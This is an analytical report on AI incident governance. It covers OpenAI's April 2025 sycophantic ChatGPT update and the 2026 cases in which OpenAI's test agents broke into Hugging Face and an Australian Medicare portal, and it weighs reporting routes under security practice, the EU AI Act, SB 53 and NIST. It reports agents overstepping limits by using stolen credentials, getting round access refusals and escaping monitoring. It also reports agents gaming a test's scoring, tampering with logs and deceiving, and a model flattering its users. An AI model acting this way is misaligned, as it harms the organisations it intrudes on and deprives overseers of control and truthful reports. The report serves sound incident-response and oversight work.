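OpenAI does not say whether its own monitoring or its users' complaints first alerted it to the problem. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A flattering answer would be especially hard for a monitor to catch, because the service is running normally and the user may be pleased.

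Once OpenAI recognised the problem, it responded much as a good security team would, acting quickly to limit the damage and then returning to a version it trusted. The developer Willison (2025) had found OpenAI's first account of the incident thin but compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage. A CSIRT could probably have added little to the rollback itself. Outside help would have been more useful before the release, when OpenAI was deciding how much to trust its testers, and afterwards, when other people needed to know what had happened.

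### Offering the incident to the security channels

If OpenAI had reported the case to each of the security channels, CISA's playbook would not have covered it, because OpenAI had lawful authority to change its own model and CISA leaves AI safety out of scope. MITRE's AI Incident Sharing scheme would have partly fit, because OpenAI could have described the model, the affected users and how it noticed the problem, but had no attacker to report. An ISAC would have been a poor fit, because most ISAC warnings are about threats and this update gave members nothing to defend against. An ordinary CSIRT would probably have rejected the report at triage, because nobody had compromised the confidentiality, integrity or availability of ChatGPT.

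Carnegie Mellon's CERT/CC had published its note on chatbot jailbreaks only three days earlier, but nobody had to trick ChatGPT into flattering them.

Part of the difficulty is that OpenAI caused the problem and its customers were the ones at risk. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve AI agents, points out that conventional security reporting treats the system's operator as the victim. A security team that followed this convention in April 2025 would have asked what OpenAI had lost and learned very little about its customers.

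The Frontier Model Forum was probably the most promising channel. OpenAI had signed the Forum's information-sharing agreement a month earlier and could have reported the flattery as a weakness in the model. OpenAI may have told the other members privately, but it has not said so.

### Who outside OpenAI could have helped

OpenAI investigated its own mistake and decided how much to publish. In July 2025, Georgetown Law was still asking who had approved the update, how it had scored on the company's safety measures, and what tests had confirmed the fix. OpenAI had published only general descriptions of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to check them. A regulator might have obtained some of these answers by demanding documents, but no outside body appears to have been responsible for routinely asking for them.

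The second account, published a week after the release was complete, warned other developers. A company that trained its own chatbot on thumbs-up data would have known to look for the same problem. OpenAI did more than it had to, but a good security advisory also helps readers test their own systems, and OpenAI gave no test conversations and no figure for how often the faulty version had flattered people. Public datasets for measuring sycophancy already existed, as Georgetown Law notes, so an outside coordinator could have asked OpenAI to test both versions on one of them and publish the scores.

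Users had even fewer options. They could complain to OpenAI or post their conversations online, and anyone could submit an incident to the AI Incident Database. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) describes how people review each submission, but the database's editors can't examine OpenAI's logs or find out whether someone who received bad advice later became ill. Georgetown Law also asked how OpenAI had told affected users that their conversations came from a faulty model. Someone who believed the flattery that weekend might never have read a company blog post about it.

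McGregor, who runs the non-profit behind the database, offers a plausible reason for the gap. Companies need accident records to improve their products, but someone could use the same records to sue them. Security information is commercially easier to share. McGregor also suggests that governments have reason to collect accident reports because they use so many AI systems themselves.

Financial disclosure has not filled the gap either. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator before and after each one. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Half involved a type of risk that the company disclosed neither before nor afterwards. The filings covered the type of risk much more often for system failures, in 67% of cases, but a general warning that a chatbot may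 give bad answers would not have told anyone about the incident that weekend in April. As a private company, OpenAI also did not have to make such filings.

In December 2025, dozens of state and territorial attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General*. They suggested that companies handle mental health incidents as they handle cybersecurity ones, with clear reporting procedures and published timelines for detecting and responding to bad outputs. Georgetown Law (2025) had made similar proposals in November, including direct notices to exposed users and public databases of AI failures. Both sets of proposals borrow incident response procedures without sending cases to security agencies, which seems sensible for a harm with no attacker.

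### How many incidents have no attacker?

A 2021 analysis of 169 AI incidents found that 95% were unintentional, meaning they involved no attacker. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm that works for US intelligence agencies, did the analysis with the law firm BNH.AI. Brennen (2026) presented the result again in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* at NIST's workshop in May 2026.

The incidents date from 1988 to 2021, and all come from public media reports. Brennen's slides do not explain how the analysts chose the incidents or who classified them. News reports are also a poor way to count attacks, because a company that quietly removes poisoned data may never tell a journalist. The sample ends before ChatGPT appeared, so it can't show how common attacks are now.

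A newer analysis supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, took a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database and looked for the mechanism behind each. The most common was AI failure, which contributed to 89 incidents. This category covers errors, malfunctions, falling performance and bias. Most incidents were unintentional, though Hoffmann counted doubtful cases as unintentional, which may have raised that share somewhat. She also found that most attacks on AI systems in the database were experiments that caused no real-world harm.

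MIT, which uses a language model to help label every incident in the database, reports that about half were intentional. This is compatible with the 95% because the two figures measure different things. In-Q-Tel's examples of intentional incidents are all attacks on an AI system, such as data poisoning and model theft. MIT also counts people who use a working AI system to harm someone else. Its largest category is malicious actors, mostly because of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and the AI systems involved are most often used to make deepfake videos.

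A criminal who fakes a relative's voice to steal a pensioner's savings intends harm, but the voice generator may be working as its maker designed it. A CSIRT looking for a compromised AI system would find none. So the share of incidents that involve an attack on AI is probably well below MIT's figure of half, although none of these analyses gives a reliable current estimate.

The databases also count differently. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD uses language models to sort news stories. Allmendinger and colleagues screened the OECD's records for actual harm and merged duplicates that September, which left 6,129. Any percentage therefore depends heavily on what the researchers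 count.

Recent entries seem to include both misuse and system failures. In its roundup for February to April 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) put five incidents under cybersecurity and misuse and seven under failures of AI agents and automated workflows, with some overlap. Booth (2026) reports in TIME that chatbot-induced delusions, the harm closest to the April update, have been rising steadily in the database. Media attention may explain some of this rise, since reporters now know to look for such cases.

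### Two legal routes that don't require an attacker

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, both require companies to report some incidents that no attacker caused. Neither law's reporting duties were in force in April 2025, but they show how a similar case would be treated under the rules governments have chosen.

The EU defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

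- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 of the Act applies this definition to "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. A separate duty covers general-purpose models capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Their developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice.

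| Rule | Who reports | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider | National market surveillance authorities | 2 days for serious and irreversible infrastructure disruption, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The provider | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; the code sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
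| SB 53, critical safety incident | The frontier developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| SB 53, where the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | The frontier developer | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |

### The April update under EU rules

ChatGPT was a general assistant, so Article 73 probably would not have applied. The duty for general-purpose models fits better, and GPT-4o was probably capable enough to fall under it. OpenAI would then have had to decide whether the update had led to serious harm.

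The published evidence doesn't establish that the update caused serious harm. Georgetown Law describes several people who suffered badly after long conversations with ChatGPT, including one who died, but it does not tie those cases to the version released that April. The alarming conversations from that weekend show only what ChatGPT told people, and at least one of the users was pretending to be ill. Unless OpenAI learned of someone who had come to serious harm, it would probably have had nothing it was required to report.

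The EU definition could still cover such a harm if someone found it, because the definition includes indirect harm and "health" is broader than physical injury. If a user had stopped taking medication because of ChatGPT's encouragement and ended up in hospital, OpenAI might well have had to report the case. But nobody may discover ChatGPT's role, since a doctor may not ask about chatbots and a patient may not mention one.

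This problem is worse when a model has many users. If one in a million of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had stopped taking a medicine they needed, 500 people would have been in danger, spread across many countries and hospitals. Each case might look like an ordinary relapse. Sidhu and colleagues list as unresolved the related question of how to count an incident when the harm from one model is spread across many people.

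Allmendinger and colleagues point out that the EU's reports also go to authorities rather than to the public. The AI Office could use a report to question OpenAI, but another developer would learn of the fault only if officials or OpenAI chose to share it.

### The April update under SB 53

California's definition is narrower for this kind of case. Sidhu and colleagues set out the four types of "critical safety incident", none of which fits the update well:

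- *Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury.* OpenAI's own staff made the change.
- *Harm from a catastrophic risk.* LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* puts the threshold at fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damages and notes that only certain types of risk count.
- *Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.* The model behaved badly, but OpenAI could change its instructions and replace it.
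- *A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.* ChatGPT flattered its users, and there is no sign that it was trying to get around OpenAI's controls.

Only the first of these clearly involves an outsider, so the lack of an attacker would not have disqualified the April update. It would not have counted as a critical safety incident because the harm was too small, too hard to prove or of the wrong kind. The 24-hour rule would not have covered it either, because that rule applies only to critical safety incidents. The result would probably be the same under New York's RAISE Act, since it has adopted California's definition.

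It is also uncertain whether SB 53 would have covered GPT-4o. The law applies to models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*, and OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4o. If GPT-4o fell below that threshold, OpenAI would have been "encouraged, but not required" to report a critical safety incident, according to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack.

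SB 53 requires the state to give the public a way to report critical safety incidents, which the security channels mostly lack. A worried relative could use it to send in a conversation. But the emergency office only "may" review reports from the public, whereas it must review those from developers, and it has no clear duty to act on a case below the threshold.

Other developers also wouldn't learn much from the reports. The public can't obtain them through records requests, according to CalMatters (2025). State lawmakers and the governor can receive them, though possibly with trade secrets removed. From 2027 the emergency office will produce an annual summary, which *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* describes as anonymised and aggregated. Such a summary could show that chatbots were harming more people, but it might omit the detail about thumbs-up data that another developer would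 need to avoid repeating OpenAI's mistake.

A lower threshold for death or injury would not fully solve this, because the most useful time to report the April update was before anyone knew whether it had hurt someone. Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near-misses. A short near-miss report could have covered which reward signal OpenAI had added, which tests the update had passed, what the expert testers had noticed, and how the company had restored the earlier version. OpenAI published most of this voluntarily within a week, so collecting it in a standard form would not have been a great burden.

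## An AI agent as the intruder: Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal

In June and July 2026, OpenAI's models entered other organisations' computer systems, whereas the April update had put OpenAI's own customers at risk. OpenAI was training and testing AI agents internally at the time, and some of them went beyond the limits of their tests without anyone telling them to. In June, one agent entered a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. In July, a large group of agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

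For Hugging Face, this was an ordinary security breach. An outsider had used stolen credentials and read private data without authority, which would meet the US federal definition of an incident whether the outsider was a criminal or a piece of software. The company had to shut the intruder out, find out what it had taken and warn anyone affected. OpenAI's model had acted without instruction and might do so again. OpenAI's staff needed to know why, but Hugging Face's servers held little evidence of the cause. The US government has since defined a separate category for incidents without an attacker, but in July both companies had to use their existing security procedures.

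The division isn't exact, because the agents also took control of parts of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI was therefore a victim of its own model as well as the source of the breach. An alert about this network eventually led OpenAI to Hugging Face.

### The alerts before the breach

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an internal team noticed around 26 May that an agent was exchanging unauthorised messages with other agents, and agents were reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

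Another alert followed on 5 July, after an internal service crashed. This time responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. The next day they told the software's maker, JFrog, about the flaw. These steps were consistent with most incident response manuals. The tests resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents got back onto the internet by another route.

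Closing the hole and cancelling the passwords works fairly well against a human intruder, who then has to find a new way in from outside. Here, OpenAI itself kept restarting the intruder. It had also trained some of the July agents during the weeks when agents could already get round the limits, so the model may have learned to do this, and repairing one service would not undo that. Someone responsible for the model's behaviour might have asked why agents kept getting round the limits before anyone restarted the tests. But OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident detection and response did not yet know about the agents' message board or see why it mattered.

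Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), written for security managers, was blunter in its headline. Both are fair, although the June alert was harder to interpret than it looks now. The model was supposed to be hacking something, so the staff on call had to distinguish permitted from forbidden hacking, which the monitoring tool couldn't do.

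### How the two companies made the connection

| Date in July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents enter its production systems; it detects the breach and responds | Does not know |
| 16 July | Discloses the breach publicly | |
| 17 July | | Contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | | Receives an alert about its own network and sees no link to Hugging Face |
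| 20 July | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found | Concludes that its agents were probably responsible, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | | Discloses its role publicly |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole intrusion. The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no sign of tampering with its public models and was still checking whether it had lost any customer or partner data. It used its own AI for much of the detection and analysis. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, the company had not determined which model the agents used, or even whether the model ran on a company's servers or was one anybody could download.

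While investigating the 19 July alert, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says his favourite detail is that OpenAI learned it was the source when it heard that the credentials had already been revoked. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

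Ordinary security practice made this possible. Both companies had kept usable records, and a routine warning about stolen credentials let them compare findings within a day. The server name might have led Hugging Face to OpenAI anyway, but it's unclear how soon. With worse records, Hugging Face could have spent weeks looking for a criminal group.

Containment was also much easier for OpenAI, which could shut down the agent, while Hugging Face could only block access to its own systems. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests and cut most of the research network's outside connections on 20 July. By 23 July, staff reported having shut down all work with that family of models and locked away its weights, though on 29 July they found and shut down one more copy. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved and of models derived from it. A CSIRT working for Hugging Face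 could not have ordered any of these steps, and before 20 July it would not have known whom to ask.

Security organisations outside the two companies mostly treated the case as a cyberattack with an unusual perpetrator. On 21 July, the day OpenAI came forward, Thailand's national response team published a bulletin that still referred to "the attackers", ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026). Six days later, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) stated that no human had directed the attack. That report was for security chiefs whose companies run AI agents, and hundreds of them reviewed it. Much the same advice for keeping intruders out applies whether or not a human directs the attack, but a company that runs its own agents also has to consider that it could be the source of one.

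### What each investigator could see

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page account, and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page one. METR measures what AI models can do on their own, and Redwood works on keeping AI systems under control. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at the period from 7 to 13 July.

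| Investigator | What it could examine | What it could not see or did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own servers, logs and stolen credentials | Who ran the agents, which model they used and how they reasoned |
| OpenAI | Its own network, the agents' records and the model itself | Hugging Face's logs, unless Hugging Face shared them |
| CrowdStrike, a security company that advised OpenAI | The agents' actions on both companies' networks, and the effects on others | The model's behaviour, which OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to assess |
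| METR and Redwood | The agents' messages and reasoning from 7 to 13 July | The alerts of May and June and OpenAI's response to them |

The gap in the last row is serious. The independent team had the best access to the agents' reasoning, but the decision to let the test continue on 27 June fell outside the period it studied. The public has only OpenAI's account of that decision. OpenAI was candid about it and conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But when a company chooses which week outsiders may study, it also determines which of its decisions they can judge.

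Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days in total at OpenAI's premises for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They write that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. This is reassuring about what they saw, but six days is a short time to understand the conduct of about 1,200 agents.

One reader of the online version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticised the terms of access as extremely restrictive. The reader wanted a law requiring companies to grant the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gets after a plane crash, whenever an incident is sufficiently severe. The reader was criticising OpenAI, not the three investigators, who could hardly have studied the agents without the company's consent.

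### Questions about the model's reasons

A breach investigation usually asks how the intruder got in, what it took, whether it is still there and who it was. The intruder's motive is mostly useful as a clue to its identity. METR and Redwood started with the intruder's identity already settled and asked about its reasoning. A post that appears to be by one of the investigators, archived by The Code, lists some of their questions:

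- How did the agents reason about helping other agents?
- Did they know that what they were doing was undesired?
- What deception did they engage in, and how did they think about it?

The evidence for these questions is the chain of thought, the text a model produces as it works through a task. OpenAI had this text. Hugging Face did not, but it could still infer some things from the agents' actions. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later technical post-mortem, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026). The explanation at that stage was that the agents had been looking for answers to their test.

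The agents' records made the explanation more precise. According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents worked out a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. They also tried to tamper with logs. But the agents didn't all behave alike. The reader comments quote a passage in which one agent described another's conduct as "malicious" and decided not to take part.

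None of this changes much for Hugging Face, which has to replace the same credentials whatever the agents were after. It does affect the remedy for OpenAI. Clearer instructions might be enough if the agents believed they had permission, but if they knew nobody wanted this and went ahead, OpenAI has to change the training and check its other models for the same tendency. One agent's refusal is useful evidence here, because it suggests that at least that agent could recognise the problem from the information it had.

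The investigators used AI models to help them work through the records, so they had to consider whether those models might sabotage the inquiry. A forensic analyst doesn't normally have to consider that about a search tool. The archived post says the investigators had no strong reason to think the models would do so. It also says that investigations of this type will probably get harder.

OpenAI concluded, in the words of CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report, that the breach was "a failure of alignment as much as it was a failure of security". Alignment means getting a model to pursue what its developers intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. The company has promised to centralise its incident response and says it is separately reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents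 in training and testing.

METR has asked companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, including how training and deployment produced the model's "motives", according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Independent researchers would ideally run these investigations or at least review them. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major developers, and Anthropic has reported similar ones.

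### The Medicare portal, 84 days later

The Australian case happened before the Hugging Face breach but came to light after it. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when a statistics portal denied it access to some of the data it sought. The agent gained access anyway, reaching both public and non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that the material included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

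Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, didn't notice. Neither did OpenAI, until the Hugging Face breach prompted it to go back through billions of old training and test runs. Its security team had recorded the Medicare breach internally by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government e-mails and text messages tabled in parliament in November. The company wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, four weeks after that record and 84 days after the access. (In Australian time the agent got in early on 19 June, which makes it 83.)

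A victim that keeps good logs can often start an investigation itself, as Hugging Face did. In the Medicare portal case, discovery depended on OpenAI. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's e-mail. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Security teams naturally want to avoid raising a false alarm, but the delay left the portal open to anyone else who found the same flaw.

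OpenAI sent its notice to an address where the public can report security weaknesses, and called the matter a "security vulnerability". It explained that one of its models had got into the server, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But because of the inbox and heading, Services Australia first handled the message as a tip about a flaw that somebody might exploit, although an intruder had already exploited it.

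### Nine days inside the Australian government

| Date in September 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 10 September | The e-mail arrives at 2.42 am |
| Friday 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity team finds it in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours later |
| Monday 14 September | Staff begin checking whether the flaw is real |
| Tuesday 15 September | They confirm it, rate the impact as "low", tell the Australian Signals Directorate and take the portal offline |
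| Wednesday 16 September | The directorate contacts OpenAI's Australian staff |
| Thursday 17 September | The minister's senior advisers receive a briefing |
| Saturday 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

The cybersecurity team responded competently once it had the message. It verified the claim with penetration testers, who look for weaknesses by trying to break in. It also closed off the portal and searched its own logs for anything the agent had done beyond what OpenAI had reported. The log review was valuable because it let the government check OpenAI's account without relying on the company.

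The "low" rating also made sense by the usual standard, which is damage to the victim. The portal held little sensitive information, and nobody had found signs of lost personal data or continuing access. But when a government website refused the model's request, the model found a way around the refusal. That would most concern a specialist in AI safety, and a rating based on damage doesn't account for it. According to the minister's written briefing, the breach had no regulatory implications, but less than eight weeks later the Prime Minister announced a new regulator because of it.

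On 19 September an adviser in the minister's office asked Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, whether anyone had involved Australia's AI Safety Institute. He replied that nobody had, because the first priority had been to get the matter "nailed down from a cyber incident perspective", and offered to contact the institute the following week. The adviser said people would ask when the institute had been told. The institute's general manager, Kate Conroy, contacted McDonald soon afterwards.

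McDonald's order of work was reasonable, since the AI Safety Institute couldn't have closed the hole in the portal. But the institute could have started asking OpenAI about the model while his team was still checking the server. The first call with OpenAI's security staff in San Francisco, which the Australian Signals Directorate helped arrange, was set for 22 September. As far as the documents show, the agency had no written instruction to also report a breach by an AI agent to the institute.

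### The cyber, privacy and police bodies

The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, was the main national cyber body involved. It contacted OpenAI, helped Services Australia understand what the model had done and assisted with a forensic investigation that also looked for other affected government systems. The public statements came mostly from ministers. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" and said that visits to three other government sites appeared entirely normal. By early October, Information Age reported that OpenAI had confirmed that agents accessed data on at least five federal and state sites, including some non-public data.

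The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the privacy regulator, does not appear to have commented publicly on the case. Its breach reporting scheme covers personal information, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached any. Federal auditors had earlier found that Services Australia had no legal power to make other organisations tell it about breaches involving its credentials. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that the regulator agreed with the auditors that the agency should get timely notice of breaches involving identifiers such as Medicare numbers, and noted that this could require a change in the law. Such a change would not have helped in June, because the incident involved no Medicare numbers.

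The same audit shows that Services Australia often took longer than OpenAI's four weeks to report data breaches, even though it had a legal duty to report them. The agency reported 165 breaches to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25, and in 117 of those cases it took 50 days or more after learning of the breach.

The Australian Federal Police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Even with a report, it would have been unclear whom to investigate, because computer crime laws usually apply to a person who meant to gain access, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have meant the agent to enter the portal.

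### Whether the developer has to tell the victim

Kwon opened his evidence to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October with an apology. He said that OpenAI should have informed the people affected much sooner and had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The company promised to notify affected parties immediately in future, keep them updated, and extend its review of old runs back to November 2025. Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*, citing the Guardian's coverage, reports that he also accepted that OpenAI should have gone directly to government officials and said that treating the incident as a technical matter had not been enough.

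OpenAI had by then notified more than 100 organisations around the world of security incidents involving misaligned agents. The review that led to these notices covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. Few victims could afford an investigation on that scale, and none could carry it out, because the records belong to OpenAI.

Yet OpenAI sent these notices by choice. Both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the inquiry that notifying victims was currently at their discretion, and said they would welcome a law requiring it, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Security law has had little reason to put this duty on the source of a breach, because criminals can't be expected to report themselves. It instead requires the organisation that suffered the breach to report it, as CIRCIA will in the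 United States. An AI developer is an unusual source because it has an address, a legal department and often the only complete record of what happened.

Australia is considering such a duty. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations from a rapid review. One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Because the recommendation lists misaligned behaviour separately from cyber incidents, the duty could apply even when an agent hasn't broken into anything. It would then cover an event like the one on 27 June, when the agents were still mostly a problem for OpenAI.

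Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the reporting as mandatory, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published text creates no duty and sets no start date. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. It has not published the review's findings, so outsiders can't see what it concluded about the nine days. The Prime Minister's department ran the review with several of the bodies that had handled the breach, including Services Australia and the Australian Signals Directorate, and they may have judged their own response leniently.

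The government is also considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to prevent serious misconduct by their AI systems, and it expects to give some protection from penalties to those that report promptly. That protection will need to be fairly strong, because a developer that discovers a break-in from old logs may be the only party that knows about it, and its lawyers will compare the risk of reporting with the risk that the victim finds out. If the law requires notice only to a regulator, the regulator must still contact the organisation whose server the agent entered, and do it faster than the nine days the news took to reach the AI Safety Institute in September.

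## NIST's separate category for incidents without an attacker

In July 2025, a year before the Hugging Face breach, the White House used its AI Action Plan to give NIST, the federal standards body, the job of preparing response teams for AI failures. Raunak and Cihon quoted the instruction when they introduced NIST's workshop on the subject in May 2026. It calls for AI response measures in "existing incident response doctrine", for companies as well as government, so that a failed system does as little damage as possible to critical services. NIST had to add AI to the standards, frameworks and best practices that response teams use, and to their technical capabilities, such as fly-away kits, the portable equipment a team takes to a victim's site.

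*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the think tank CNAS, described the plan as a "high-level blueprint" that left questions open about who had the authority to carry it out. The report called for AI companies to help update CISA's response playbooks and for a permanent way to review incidents afterwards.

The plan also gave NIST a problem, because the plan covers what happens "if systems fail", including when an engineer misplaces a decimal point. The doctrine that NIST had to extend mostly excludes such accidental failures.

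### AI as the object and AI as the subject

At the workshop on 14 May 2026, Raunak and Cihon proposed dividing AI incidents into two categories. An AI system is the object of an incident when someone attacks it, and the subject when its use or failure causes the damage.

| | AI cybersecurity incident | AI-induced incident |
|---|---|---|
| Working definition | The one in CISA's playbook, which requires a threat to a security property "without lawful authority" | The development, use or malfunction of an AI system caused harm |
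| NIST's examples | Prompt injection (malicious instructions fed to a model), model theft, data poisoning, compromised suppliers | *Misuse:* help with a bioweapon; a state's hacking campaign run through several accounts. *Malfunction:* invented facts; gaming a test's scoring; sycophancy that encourages delusions or self-harm; failures in critical infrastructure |

The second definition doesn't mention lawful authority, so the engineer's mistake would qualify if the wrong dose hurt someone. The list also includes an entry that closely describes ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025. This covers both cases much better than the playbook does.

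But the second definition requires harm to have happened, whereas the definition of a cybersecurity incident also covers imminent harm. A health company that catches a bad dosage table the night before release has therefore not had an AI-induced incident. The April update may not qualify either, because the published evidence doesn't establish that it seriously hurt anyone.

The second category also includes many incidents with attackers whose target is not the AI, such as a state that uses a chatbot to plan break-ins. McGregor, who spoke at the same workshop, used three groups instead: accidents, security incidents in which the AI is the target, and misuse. He added that misuse becomes a security matter when the model has guardrails, because anyone who gets a hosted model to answer a request it is supposed to refuse has beaten its defences. CERT/CC took much the same view when it published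 its jailbreak notes. Under NIST's scheme, an incident in which someone tricks a model into helping with a bioweapon could belong in either category, since the trick is an adversarial input and the result is criminal assistance.

In-Q-Tel (2026) instead puts everything from stolen models to user error under a single "AI incident" label, so people can report a problem without diagnosing it first. McGregor's three groups are probably the most practical for responders, though, because a company stops misuse by closing accounts and perhaps calling the police, but deals with a malfunction by changing the model or going back to an earlier one. NIST lists misuse and malfunction separately within its second category, so it could still write different advice for each.

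Besides victim and deceiver, Nelson listed a third role for AI in an incident, which is to multiply someone's efforts, for example by running an attacker's whole campaign or helping a defender spot intruders. None of the three roles covers an agent that breaks into a server without being asked to, as OpenAI's agent did with the Medicare portal five weeks later. The omission is no great fault, since Nelson's subject was attacks, but it shows how new the problem still looked in May.

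NIST planned two workstreams to match its categories. One would update cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI, and the other would produce recommendations on misuse and malfunction, focused on harm "particularly to national security and public safety". This emphasis could affect which incidents the recommendations cover as much as the category itself does. A dosing error in a chatbot that thousands of patients use plainly concerns public safety, but NIST might decide that one user's self-harm does not, even though it gives self-harm as an example in its own slides.

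### The workshop report and a possible Part B

On 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced Internal Report 8621, which came out of a workshop attended by more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and other groups. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term an executive order directs federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence" in their official communications, as ExecutiveGov explains. NIST's AI centre, CAISI, accordingly became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

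Participants thought that the usual response process could break down with AI. The report warns, in a passage MeriTalk quotes, that life cycles designed for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete when applied to SI". ExecutiveGov gives several of the reasons:

- Ordinary monitoring of networks and user accounts may not pick up a change in a model's behaviour or an agent doing something it shouldn't.
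- An agent can use several tools and services at once, so cutting off one machine may not stop it.
- A model may answer the same question differently the next time, which makes an incident hard to reproduce.
- The logs, the model's documentation and the ability to fix it may belong to different companies.

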